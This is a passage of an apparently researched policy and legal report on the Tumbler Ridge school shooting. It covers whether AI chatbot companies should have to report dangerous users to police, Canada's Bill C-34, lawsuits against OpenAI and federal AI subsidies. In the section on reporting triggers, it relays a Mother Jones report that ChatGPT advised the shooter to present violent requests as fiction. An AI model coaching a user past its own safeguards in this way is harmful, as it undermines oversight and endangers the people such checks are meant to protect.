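The trigger is harder to draft. A stated plan, a named target, access to weapons and a near date all make a threat more alarming, but a law that required all of them would exclude most cases in which an early report could help. Access to weapons is an especially poor requirement because a chatbot company usually can't tell whether a user has a gun, while the police often can. In Tumbler Ridge, the police had once removed guns from the shooter's home and later returned them. A better law would list these as factors for the company to weigh and leave the question of guns to the police.

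A drafter must also specify how sure the company has to be. Canadian courts distinguish reasonable grounds to *suspect*, which means a reasonable possibility based on objective facts, from reasonable grounds to *believe*, which means a reasonable probability. The child abuse material law uses "believe". That standard would be hard to meet for a future attack, since even a specialist who had interviewed the user might hesitate to call violence probable.

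A deadline of "as soon as feasible" is flexible but hard to enforce, so the law could add a fixed limit, such as 24 hours after a trained reviewer concludes that a case meets the test. The limit should not run from the automated flag, since that would push companies to send unreviewed flags to the police. It also should not depend on senior managers agreeing. At OpenAI, some employees wanted to call the police and their managers refused, so a deadline that began only when managers agreed would never have started.

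Reports also need a clear destination. Two days after the shooting, OpenAI had to ask the province how to reach the RCMP. A single national desk could receive every report, work out where the user lives and pass the case to the right detachment. The RCMP already runs a national centre that does this for online child exploitation.

A company that risks a huge fine for failing to report, but nothing for reporting by mistake, will report almost everything. Bill C-34's general penalties reach $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, as DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains, and a company can defend itself by proving due diligence. A similar defence would suit a reporting duty because it would let the regulator punish a company that had no competent process, or that overruled its reviewers without recording a reason, while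 sparing one that took care but still made a mistake. Protection from lawsuits over good-faith reports should cover individual employees as well as the company.

After receiving a report, officers can search for earlier calls to the same address, check for a firearms licence and visit the user. Under the Criminal Code, they can ask a judge for a warrant to seize weapons when a person's possession of them endangers anyone's safety. In some circumstances, B.C.'s Mental Health Act also allows them to take a person to a doctor. A report does not automatically trigger any of these steps. A law that required OpenAI to report but did not require police to respond would risk shifting the inaction from the company to the police, so it should at least require police to carry out and record a threat assessment.

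### Three wordings and the June 2025 account

Little is public about the June chats except that they involved gun-violence scenarios over several days and that some of the employees who discussed them feared a real attack. Nobody has published evidence that the shooter named a target or a date that month. The table applies three possible reporting triggers to those facts.

| A company must report when there is ... | Where the wording comes from | Would it have required a call in June 2025? |
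|---|---|---|
| a clear and imminent risk of death or serious harm to an identifiable person or group | *Smith v. Jones*, with the permission turned into a duty | Probably not |
| a user who states an intention to kill or seriously injure someone | The crisis rule in Bill C-34, adapted | Unclear without the chats |
| reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | The disclosure rule in Bill C-34, adapted | Probably yes |

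The June chats probably would not have met the *Smith v. Jones* test, because no identifiable victim or group is known from them. They could have met it if the shooter had mentioned her old school, since a school's pupils and staff are an identifiable group and the Court does not require a date to find a threat urgent. OpenAI's referral threshold at the time was close to this test, so writing the test into law might have changed nothing.

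The second wording depends on the user stating an intention, as in "I am going to". A user who asks for a scene in which a character does the same thing has not stated one, at least on the surface. This would make the rule easy to evade by presenting violent requests as fiction, which Mother Jones later reported ChatGPT had advised the shooter to do. Eby's phrase, about using the tools "to plan harm", has a similar weakness, because the duty applies only if a reviewer can recognise planning.

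The third wording would very likely have required a call. Several employees whose job included judging such material thought the user might be dangerous, based on what she had written. Suspicion is a low standard, so even though OpenAI could have replied that its managers reasonably disagreed, it would be difficult to show that nobody could reasonably have suspected danger when some of its own staff did. Such a broad standard would also lead to reports about many people who will never hurt anyone.

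American practice offers a possible middle course. United States law permits online companies to disclose customer data in an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the U.S. Justice Department, uses that language to define a "threat to life" and says such threats "may be imminent or potential". A Canadian law could cover both kinds, so that a company could not reject a case merely because the attack seemed distant. The law would still need to specify how likely the attack must be, because almost any violent conversation is a potential threat.

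### A hypothetical on false alarms

An example with invented numbers shows why a reporting duty depends so heavily on human review. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, 10 of whom are planning serious violence. An automated detector catches 9 of those 10 but also wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 of the other users.

That error rate produces about 10,000 false flags because it applies to almost 10 million people. If the company sent every flag to the police, officers would have to search through about 10,009 people to find 9 real planners, or fewer than one in a thousand.

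Now suppose human reviewers examine the flags, clear 99% of the innocent users and keep all 9 planners. That leaves about 100 false reports and 9 true ones, so roughly one report in twelve concerns a real planner. That ratio seems tolerable if a report leads to a background check and perhaps a conversation at the door, but it would be terrible if each report led to an armed raid.

The result changes quickly with the quality of the review:

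| Share of false flags that reviewers clear | False reports to police | True reports | Share of reports that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 1,000 | 9 | about 1% |
| 99% | about 100 | 9 | about 8% |
| 99.9% | about 10 | 9 | about 47% |

Reviewing 10,000 flags at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours, which is less than two employees work in a year. At that volume, cost is a weak excuse for poor review. But a detector that ran again every week would create new false flags each time, and the total would grow.

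The assumption that reviewers keep every true case is the one most at odds with Tumbler Ridge, where the automated system worked but the decision after human review went wrong. Stricter reviewers refer fewer innocent people to police, but they also dismiss some people who are planning violence. A government setting a threshold would have to decide how many mistakes of each kind the public should accept. Nobody will have the data to do that well until companies publish their referral numbers and police publish the outcomes.

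### Objections

Civil liberties groups object that a reporting duty would require mass surveillance. Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, argues against Bill C-34's AI provisions in an Epoch Times column, saying that a company cannot find the dangerous conversations without examining a vast number of lawful ones. He is right, but large companies already do this. TSPA, a professional association for people who handle safety at online platforms, describes investigating and disclosing the threats a platform detects as an ordinary part of the work. A law could apply only to what a company's reviewers have seen and state that companies have no duty to search, as the child abuse material law does, but a company could then escape the reporting duty by looking less.

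Neilson also warns that police would receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. A law could limit this by confining the first report to the user's identity and the passages that caused concern, and by requiring a court order for the rest of the account. With that limit, the objection does not defeat the proposal.

Some people will stop confiding in a chatbot if they think their messages might be reported to the police. This is a serious drawback, because a person with frightening thoughts may be using the chatbot because talking to a human feels too risky. The law could reduce the harm by limiting police reports to cases of danger to others and referring people who threaten only themselves to crisis services. Reviewers could still consider suicidal statements as context when the same user also describes attacking others, since threat assessors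 treat the combination as a warning sign. This would not reassure everyone, and no study of the Tumbler Ridge case can measure how many people would stay silent.

Police forces might receive more reports than they can review. In the hypothetical, careful review by companies leaves around 109 reports, or about two a week if they arrive over a year, which a national desk could handle, but careless review leaves ten times as many. Neilson expects companies to send false positives to police "out of an abundance of caution", and the penalties described above would encourage this unless the regulator also audited the quality of reports.

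A reporting duty cannot cover determined users who move to a model on their own computer, where no company sees the conversation. But convenience keeps many people on the big services even when they have reason to leave. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second OpenAI account and, if the allegations about her later chats are correct, kept using ChatGPT after the company banned her. The more serious gap in this case is Discord, where she allegedly discussed the attack with another person for months. DLA Piper notes that Bill C-34 excludes private messaging features, so a duty built on its definitions would not have covered those messages either.

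### Why the power is mainly federal

Parliament's authority over criminal law is the most natural basis for a reporting duty, because the rule would use a penalty to prevent violence. Parliament also regulates communications networks that cross provincial borders. A single national rule would also keep arguments about whose law applies from delaying a report when, for example, a user in Alberta threatens a school in B.C. through a company in California.

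B.C. could still act alone. It already requires hospitals to tell the police about gunshot and stab wounds, and anyone with reason to believe that a child needs protection to report it to the authorities. Those duties are easy to enforce because the hospitals and most of the people concerned are in the province. Enforcement against a foreign technology company is harder, though B.C. has tried. In 2025, a B.C. tribunal ordered the social media company X to pay $100,000 under a provincial law on intimate images, over an image that X had blocked for viewers in Canada but not elsewhere.

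A company might challenge a provincial reporting law modelled on these examples by arguing that it is really criminal law, and the outcome would be uncertain. Safer options for the province include stating in its privacy statute that a company may report a serious threat even when no attack is imminent, setting up one police contact for AI companies, and making a reporting policy a condition of selling AI services to provincial bodies. The last option would apply Eby's idea of government as an early customer, though he did not connect that idea to reporting.

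### What Ottawa has done

Solomon's dealings with OpenAI in February and March 2026 produced only voluntary promises. The legislation came from another minister, Marc Miller, who is responsible for culture and identity. The government reconvened an expert group on online safety between March and May, according to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, and introduced the bill on 10 June.

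C-34 is mostly about social media, and its most prominent provision would bar children under 16 from holding accounts. But it would also impose duties on chatbot companies and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to enforce them. Under section 51, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a person is immediately available. DLA Piper considers this requirement "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge.

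Section 51 does not require the company to tell anyone about the user. Neilson suggests that a "crisis intervention service" might include the RCMP, but the text quoted by Freezenet requires the chatbot to direct the *user* to the service and does not mention sending the conversation there. A person who intends to attack a school can ignore the referral.

The bill deals with police notification separately, in its part on transparency. Every regulated company would have to file a "digital safety plan" with the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan would have to describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the company uses to decide whether to notify the police of a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, companies would also have to disclose how often they notify the police of such risks.

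The main difference between this bill and Eby's proposal is the words "if any", because a company with no policy on calling the police could comply by saying so. DLA Piper reaches the same conclusion, contrasting the duty to publish policies with a duty to act on an incident. The bill is closer to Michael Geist's position than to Eby's. Geist, a law professor, had called for more transparency instead of more police reporting.

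Disclosure could still be useful. C-34 would require OpenAI to supply the number of cases it refers to the police, a figure it has not published. Regulators could compare companies' referral rates and ask why a service with millions of users had reported nobody. They could also use the data to set a sensible threshold later.

The bill might allow regulations to set a minimum reporting threshold. Section 52 would require chatbot companies to implement "any measures" that regulations prescribe for situations in which a user expresses an intention to cause death or serious injury. Calling the police could be such a measure, and Freezenet interprets the bill as leaving that question to future regulations. This approach is legally uncertain, because a court might want clearer wording from Parliament before it accepted a regulation that forces companies to hand over private conversations. It would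 also apply only to users who *express* an intention, and it is unclear whether that wording covers the June account.

It would also be slow. The Commission does not exist yet, and Torys notes that it would have to publish each draft regulation for public comment. DLA Piper expects that it may take years for all the provisions to come into force, even if Parliament passes the bill quickly. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step whose effectiveness would depend on the details.

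The House of Commons debated C-34 in October. By early November the bill was before the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). Geist criticised the government for leaving dozens of important questions to regulations. He testified on 1 December, the same day as Miller, and concentrated on the under-16 ban, the reliance on regulations and online hate, according to *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (Geist, 2026).

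Miller told the committee that online hate has real consequences and cited Tumbler Ridge as an example. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that one day of public testimony remained and that the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. It describes proposals on age checks, the definition of hate, addictive design and digital education, but none for a duty to report dangerous users. The governing Liberals have a majority, so they could add one. The bill would then need to pass its remaining stages in the Commons and every stage in the Senate.

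Solomon has spoken about safety in broader terms. Jäger (2026), in *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*, reported that on 10 November he promised a digital regulator that would "have teeth" and cited $50 million more for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, whose work includes "incident reporting". When a reporter asked whether Canada should slow its adoption of AI and whether it had enough safeguards, Solomon turned to advanced systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. A government could learn from that kind of incident reporting that a model had malfunctioned, but telling the police that a user may be dangerous is a separate matter.

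### B.C.'s request, before and after the election

The day after C-34's introduction, Niki Sharma, then B.C.'s attorney general, said the bill could not come soon enough but fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The missing reporting threshold is an obvious shortfall, given what Eby had asked for a month earlier.

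By September, Sharma had written to federal ministers with proposals to amend the Criminal Code and create a "pathway to human accountability for AI's actions", she said when announcing the province's lawsuit against OpenAI (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*). Unlike a reporting threshold, which sets out what a company must do before an attack, criminal liability punishes someone afterwards. It changes behaviour beforehand only if executives know what conduct would expose them to it.

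Ottawa did not take up her proposal. The office of Sean Fraser, the justice minister, replied that criminal law was already "technology-neutral" and pointed to C-34. Prime Minister Mark Carney said on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety that session, but The Canadian Press could not establish whether he meant C-34 or a new bill (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says*, 2026). Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in B.C., told the agency that existing offences together with C-34 would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. He argued that the bill's new duties would make it easier to hold AI companies responsible in court. However, Diab was discussing harmful chatbot answers, and a company could prevent all of those without reporting a dangerous user to the police.

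As far as news coverage shows, Lorne Doerkson's government had announced no position on a reporting threshold by early December. AI was not among the priorities he set out after the election, so the silence does not amount to a rejection. But it leaves the proposal without its main sponsor while the federal committee prepares its amendments. The new cabinet could drop the idea without repealing anything, because Eby's government had called for a threshold but had not written one into B.C. law.

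## What do the lawsuits against OpenAI claim, and where do they stand?

By the end of September 2026, OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits in the federal court for Northern California over the Tumbler Ridge shooting: seven from victims' families, 30 from people who were at the school, and one from British Columbia. All the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have called the police about the shooter's account in June 2025. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' and survivors' cases so that B.C. courts can hear them, and no ruling on that request has turned up. Wherever the cases are heard, the plaintiffs' hardest task will be to prove that a call would have prevented the attack.

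### From asking for rules to going to court

The first seven suits were filed on 29 April, two weeks before Eby spoke at Web Summit. They name Sam Altman as a defendant along with OpenAI. They concern five people who died and two who were injured, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*. One of the injured is a 12-year-old girl. Her family filed a separate claim against five OpenAI entities while she was still in critical condition, the Western Standard reported.

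In May, Eby asked for a reporting rule, and neither of the two journalists' accounts mentions him talking about suing. On 7 July, Attorney General Niki Sharma announced that the province had hired lawyers in B.C. and California. She said the province would try to hold both OpenAI and its "decision-makers" accountable (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. prepping lawsuit against OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge tragedy, attorney general says*).

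Mediation to reach a settlement had failed by early September, and Eby blamed OpenAI. On 3 September he said that the 30 new suits filed the day before were the result of the company walking away from the process, and he called that withdrawal inexcusable and disgraceful (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). Mediation is usually confidential, so outsiders can't easily check this. "Walking away" could describe a company that never negotiated seriously or one that left after refusing a demand it thought far too high.

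*OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that the 30 new plaintiffs include staff and students of the secondary school. Their complaints accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's public image ahead of public safety, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The accusation against executives matters for damages as well as blame. In California, a jury can award punitive damages against a company only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud by someone near the top, so an honest misjudgment by a reviewer would not be enough.

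Eby had said the province would join the litigation if doing so did not interfere with the families' access to justice. The province filed its own suit on 21 September, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). It had been preparing the case since at least July, so the election campaign alone does not explain the suit, although the filing came less than five weeks before the vote.

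### What the plaintiffs must prove

Edelson (2026), the law firm that filed the April suits, lists negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability among the claims.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care, broke it, and so caused their injuries | The law seldom requires anyone to protect strangers from a third person |
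| Wrongful death | A legal wrong by OpenAI caused the death, and relatives suffered a loss | It fails if the underlying claim fails |
| Product liability | A defect in ChatGPT helped cause the harm | The full chats are not public |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI knew of the wrong and gave substantial help | Suspecting that a user is dangerous is different from knowing of an attack |

The negligence claim is the strongest because it depends least on the missing chats. OpenAI has admitted that it banned the account and considered calling the police. Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the April complaint also alleges the company had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". If that phrase is a category name in OpenAI's system, reviewers may have seen only violent talk, not planning. The flag would still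 help show that the company knew the account might be dangerous.

The plaintiffs must first persuade a court that OpenAI had a duty to act. Their best precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. A patient had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man, but he later killed her. The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

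OpenAI can reply that it treats nobody and that its relationship with a chatbot user is nothing like a therapist's with a patient. It can also cite *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), in which the same court found no duty to warn because there was no identifiable victim. A county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, without saying which one, and he did so within a day. No one has published evidence that the shooter named a target in June 2025, so *Thompson* is a serious obstacle for the plaintiffs. But the court ruled that way partly because it feared hampering the release and rehabilitation of offenders, a concern that doesn't apply to a software company.

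The product claim concerns what ChatGPT told the shooter, and it could succeed even if OpenAI had no duty to alert anyone. If the conversations that Mother Jones described are real, lawyers could argue that a safely designed chatbot would have ended them. In a 2025 case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, which suggests that such claims can survive an early challenge. OpenAI could answer that a chatbot's words are protected speech, or that it is covered by the federal law shielding websites from liability for other people's content. The second argument is weak for text that OpenAI's own model wrote. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general brought a broader case against OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it presented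 ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not.

Aiding and abetting looks like the weakest claim. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it used their services. That case concerned a federal anti-terrorism statute, but it shows that American courts require much more than providing an ordinary service. OpenAI had also closed the only account it is known to have recognised as dangerous.

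To hold Altman personally liable, the plaintiffs need evidence that he took part in the decision, because an executive is not liable just for running a company that did wrong. The province alleges that he did take part. Internal messages from June 2025 could confirm or refute this, and the plaintiffs could demand them if the cases reach discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

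### Why the province's claim is unusual

Unlike a bereaved parent's lawsuit over a child's death, a government's lawsuit to recover what it spent after a crime is an unfamiliar kind of claim. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the Substack writer kylaleelawyer says the province's legal theory is new and the obstacles are real.

In July, Sharma said the province wanted help with the cost of replacing the school where the shooting took place. Ottawa and B.C. had pledged $200 million for the new school and a health centre. The province has also paid for medical treatment and policing.

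California courts are wary of such claims. In *County of San Luis Obispo v. Abalone Alliance* (1986), a county tried to make anti-nuclear protesters pay for the police it had deployed against them. The appeal court refused, because a government ordinarily cannot recover the cost of public services from a wrongdoer unless a statute allows it. The main reason for this rule is that taxpayers already fund those services, and legislators should decide whether to shift the cost to wrongdoers.

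Damage to public property is easier to claim for, which may help the province recover the cost of replacing the school. But the building is probably still usable, so OpenAI could argue that the government chose to replace it out of compassion and that the attack did not make this physically necessary. The province would answer that nobody could reasonably expect the children to go back. Eby had promised families three days after the shooting that students would not have to.

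B.C.'s Health Care Costs Recovery Act lets the province claim what it spent, and expects to spend, on treating a person whom someone else wrongfully injured. The province would still have to prove OpenAI's wrongdoing, and a California judge would have to agree to apply the B.C. law. B.C. passed special statutes for tobacco and opioids that let it sue for the combined cost of treating a whole population. Eby's government introduced a more general version in 2024, aimed partly at social media companies, but shelved it after those companies agreed to talks.

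### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's first defence is that the lawsuits belong in Canada. By 2 September it was asking the judge to send the early suits there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by 18 September. The motions rely on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine under which a court may decline a case that a court elsewhere is better placed to hear. A dismissal on this ground would not clear OpenAI of liability, because the plaintiffs could sue again in B.C. Judges usually require the defendant to accept the other court's authority before they dismiss a case this way.

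OpenAI's argument has some force. The police officers, health workers and school officials who dealt with the shooter are in B.C., and a California court cannot compel them to testify. It also argues that the shooting involves B.C.'s own policies on policing, mental health, guns and schools, and that the province's interest in these matters "far outweighs" California's interest in regulating local companies. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a case about a plane crash in Scotland, the US Supreme Court held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than an American plaintiff's.

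However, OpenAI made the decision at the centre of every suit and has its headquarters in San Francisco, so it is in a weak position to complain about having to defend itself there. The province, whose interests OpenAI cites as a reason to move the cases, has itself chosen to sue in California.

The choice of court could determine how much the families receive. B.C.'s Family Compensation Act generally limits relatives to their financial losses, which may be close to nothing when a child dies. For injured survivors, the Supreme Court of Canada has since 1978 capped damages for pain and suffering at $100,000 in 1978 dollars. California has no general cap and allows relatives to claim for lost love and companionship. Keeping the cases in San Francisco would not guarantee larger awards, because a California judge might apply B.C. law to some of these questions. The families would also find it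 hard to use this difference as an argument for staying in California, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Piper* that less favourable law elsewhere should not ordinarily carry much weight.

Under B.C.'s Apology Act, a court cannot treat an apology as evidence of fault, even if it includes an admission. Federal courts in California have no equally broad rule, so the families' lawyers could try to show Altman's apology letter to a jury there.

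In a B.C. court, OpenAI could ask for the federal government to pay part of any damages because of how the police acted. American courts generally cannot hear a damages claim against Canada over policing within Canada. The provincial government might also have to pay, because B.C.'s Police Act makes it liable for wrongs that provincial constables commit on duty, including RCMP officers in a town as small as Tumbler Ridge. The province therefore has a financial reason, as well as a moral one, to want a court to find OpenAI at fault.

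### Would a call have prevented the attack?

The phrase "could have prevented" in B.C.'s complaint falls short of what the law requires. Courts in both places generally ask whether proper care *would probably* have prevented the harm. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), a delivery worker sued the owners of a California apartment complex over poor security after several men assaulted her there. She lost because she could not show that more guards or working gates would probably have kept her attackers out.

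That standard is hard to meet when prevention depends on several steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was an 80% chance the police would have taken OpenAI's report seriously, a 70% chance they would then have kept guns away from the shooter, and a 70% chance she would not have attacked without those guns. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is only 39%. The plaintiffs would need to show that the steps were more certain than this, or that the police and doctors would also have had a good chance of stopping her in other ways, such as through psychiatric treatment.

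The police had visited the shooter several times for mental health reasons and had sometimes taken her into custody for assessment, according to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026). OpenAI can argue that officers who had met her and seen her home would have learned little from a chatbot log. The plaintiffs can reasonably reply that the known visits mostly concerned her illness and the danger she posed to herself, so messages about shooting other people would have been new to the police.

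#### The returned guns

The strongest evidence about what the police might have done concerns the family's guns, and the accounts conflict. In February the RCMP said that officers had seized firearms from the home "a couple of years ago" and that their owner had successfully petitioned a court to get them back. But Global News reported that Deputy Commissioner Dwayne McDonald said police had never seized the two guns they believed the shooter had used, one at the school and one at the home.

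American court documents contradict at least part of McDonald's statement. The FBI's October complaint against James Bryant, the alleged accomplice, describes an SKS semi-automatic rifle that the RCMP had once confiscated, according to The Canadian Press' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter's guns, including 'SKS' once confiscated by RCMP* (2026). In November, Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* reported on another filing. Police found two guns at the school and McDonald's statement covered only one of them, so both accounts could be true. He may also have been wrong, since he spoke three days into the investigation. The RCMP's seizure records should list serial numbers, and comparing them with those on the recovered guns would settle the question.

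If the allegation is true, OpenAI could blame the police. They would have had one of the weapons and let it be returned, which makes it harder to believe that a phone call would have led them to act firmly. But the allegation also helps the plaintiffs, because it would mean that the police had been able to remove a gun from this home and that whoever approved its return didn't know about the June chats.

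The date the police returned the guns is therefore crucial. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the family got them back roughly a month before the shooting. If so, the police may still have had the guns in June 2025, and a report from OpenAI would have reached them while they could still oppose the return. That timing would help the plaintiffs most, since keeping guns is easier than finding grounds to seize them again. If the guns went back before June, the police would have needed a new warrant. Canadian judges can also restrict access to guns in a household where someone under a weapons ban lives, so the owner's valid licence would not have ruled out action.

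Taking the guns away would probably have made a difference. According to the FBI complaint, Bryant said that the shooter stole firearms and ammunition from the family's safe and hid them in her room. She might have found other guns in the eight months after June, but finding them would have been harder for a teenager in a remote town.

#### The alleged accomplice

Bryant's alleged silence about the plan does not excuse OpenAI, which had decided not to call the police months before Bryant and the shooter allegedly began to discuss the attack. The law accepts that a single harm can have several causes. The shooter's own crime would not necessarily relieve OpenAI of responsibility either, since a duty to report would exist to prevent violence by dangerous users.

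Bryant's alleged role weakens the product claim more. Prosecutors allege that, the day before the attack, the shooter said she did not want to go ahead unless she knew "for certain" that someone would livestream it. If so, another person's promise may have influenced her final decision more than anything a chatbot wrote. Bryant and the shooter exchanged nearly 74,000 texts, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. prosecution opposes release of alleged co-conspirator in B.C. mass shooting* (2026). Bryant has pleaded not guilty, and her lawyers argue that the government has misconstrued the messages.

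A jury could find OpenAI liable but assign most of the blame to others. In California, a defendant pays only its own percentage of damages for pain, grief and similar losses, so if OpenAI were found 10% responsible, it would pay 10% of that part of the award. In B.C., a defendant who shares the blame can generally be made to pay an innocent victim in full and then has to pursue the others for their shares. OpenAI would prefer a B.C. court, where the award could be smaller but OpenAI could have to pay more of it.

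On the present evidence, a call in June 2025 would have given the police a real chance to stop the attack, but nobody has yet shown that they would probably have done so. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if records showed that the police still held the guns that month.

### The latest stage

The most recent confirmed steps in the civil cases are OpenAI's motions to dismiss and the province's complaint, both filed in September. As far as is known, no court has decided whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police, whether ChatGPT helped with the attack, or whether Altman overruled his staff. If the judge rejects the motions over where the cases should be heard, OpenAI can still argue that the complaints fail as a matter of law. Bryant's criminal trial, due in 2027, could put the texts and the history of the guns on the public record before any civil jury hears about them.

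Lorne Doerkson's government inherited the province's suit after the October election, and no statement has turned up on whether it will continue the case. Under the federal court's rules, a plaintiff can withdraw without the judge's permission until the defendant files a formal answer or asks for summary judgment. A motion to dismiss does not remove that right. The new cabinet could therefore end B.C.'s case by filing a short notice, and the 37 suits by families and survivors would continue.

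## How are Ottawa and B.C. courting AI companies, and what does the public get back?

Ottawa and British Columbia court AI companies with subsidised computing, help financing data centres, share purchases and promises of government contracts. Most of the money is federal. Neither government can yet show much return, partly because many of the programmes are new and partly because the biggest promised benefits are hard to trace to any one programme. The showpiece of May 2026 was a cluster of three Telus data centres, but Telus's involvement in two of them ended in November.

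### Cheaper computing

Companies that train or run AI models usually rent specialised chips, which can be a start-up's largest expense. The federal AI Compute Access Fund pays part of it. Under the *Program Guide* (2025) from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, a firm can apply for help with computing costs of between $100,000 and $5 million, up to March 2028. The fund covers two-thirds of the cost of computing done in Canada and, until March 2027, half the cost of computing done abroad.

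Applicants must have fewer than 500 employees, a research team in Canada, and either revenue or a substantial early round of outside investment. The firm pays its computing bill and then claims the subsidy. ISED takes no share of the intellectual property, but applicants must explain how it will benefit Canadians.

ISED may waive repayment of the subsidy entirely for a project with strong benefits to Canada, while a successful applicant with weaker benefits must repay it. A third kind of agreement cancels some repayments if the firm meets milestones, such as registering significant intellectual property in Canada. The firms that ISED expects to benefit Canada most are therefore the least likely to repay anything. That is reasonable if Canada benefits in other ways, such as through wages, taxes and useful products, but somebody has to check that it does.

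Solomon was due to announce funding at Web Summit on 12 May, the day Eby spoke, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon to attend Web Summit Vancouver* (2026). He announced $66 million for 44 companies, an average of $1.5 million each, in the first major payout from a $300 million budget (refdesk.ca's *Ottawa Awards $66M to 44 AI Companies*). ProposalForge's *AI Compute Access Fund*, a list of the awards, puts two Vancouver firms near the top: Spare Labs, which makes public transit software, with $3.4 million, and Variational AI, which works on drug discovery, with $3.1 million. The figure for Spare Labs is slightly more than two-thirds of $5 million, so the list may not match the final agreements exactly.

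Solomon described the fund as oversubscribed, and in June the government promised another $700 million for it. Heavy demand for a two-thirds discount shows that computing is expensive, but the discount could still be poor value for taxpayers.

The fund also doesn't require suppliers to be under Canadian control, even though it is part of a "sovereign" computing strategy. A multinational counts as a Canadian supplier if it has a registered Canadian entity and keeps the computers and data in the country. A start-up can therefore collect the higher subsidy while renting from an American company's data centre in Canada.

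### Help for data centres

The compute fund is one of three parts of a $2 billion federal plan announced in the 2024 budget. The other two are public supercomputers and support for private data centres, according to the *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* (2026) entry in an OECD database.

Ottawa has offered up to $890 million over seven years for the supercomputer, and a for-profit company can take part only as a member of a consortium, according to Torys (2026). Such announcements are hard to add together because they overlap. The 2025 budget promised $925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, but only about $126 million of that was new and the other $800 million came from money the previous budget had already set aside, according to Unpublished's *Carney's budget reveals $925.6 million plan to support 'sovereign public AI infrastructure'*.

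Support for private data centres, by contrast, has so far consisted mostly of negotiation. Under ISED's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, companies could propose Canadian projects of more than 100 MW from 15 January to 15 February 2026. ISED asked about cost, readiness, energy, sovereignty, economic benefit and Indigenous participation. The minister can then sign non-binding memorandums of understanding with the most promising applicants, in which both sides agree to keep talking.

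A senior official told The Logic that help could be a revenue guarantee or an *offtake agreement*, in which the government promises to buy a set amount of computing. Either promise helps a developer borrow, since lenders want to know that somebody will pay for the computers. A guarantee costs the government little if the data centre fills up with customers, but if demand collapses, the government has to pay, probably on several projects at once.

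The federal government extended this approach in its November 2026 budget, promising to use guarantees and offtake agreements to give Canadian AI companies access to 500 MW of sovereign computing (BetaKit, *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge*, 2026). Boston Consulting Group estimates that Canada has about 300 MW of AI data centre capacity in total, according to BetaKit.

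The budget pledge addresses a real problem. A data centre developer needs large commitments from customers before it can borrow to build, and strong demand lets it choose its customers. It will usually prefer a rich foreign company with a good credit rating to a young Canadian one. Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister who helped design the computing strategy, called this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Ottawa appears to plan to pool the orders of many small firms and guarantee that the data centre will be paid.

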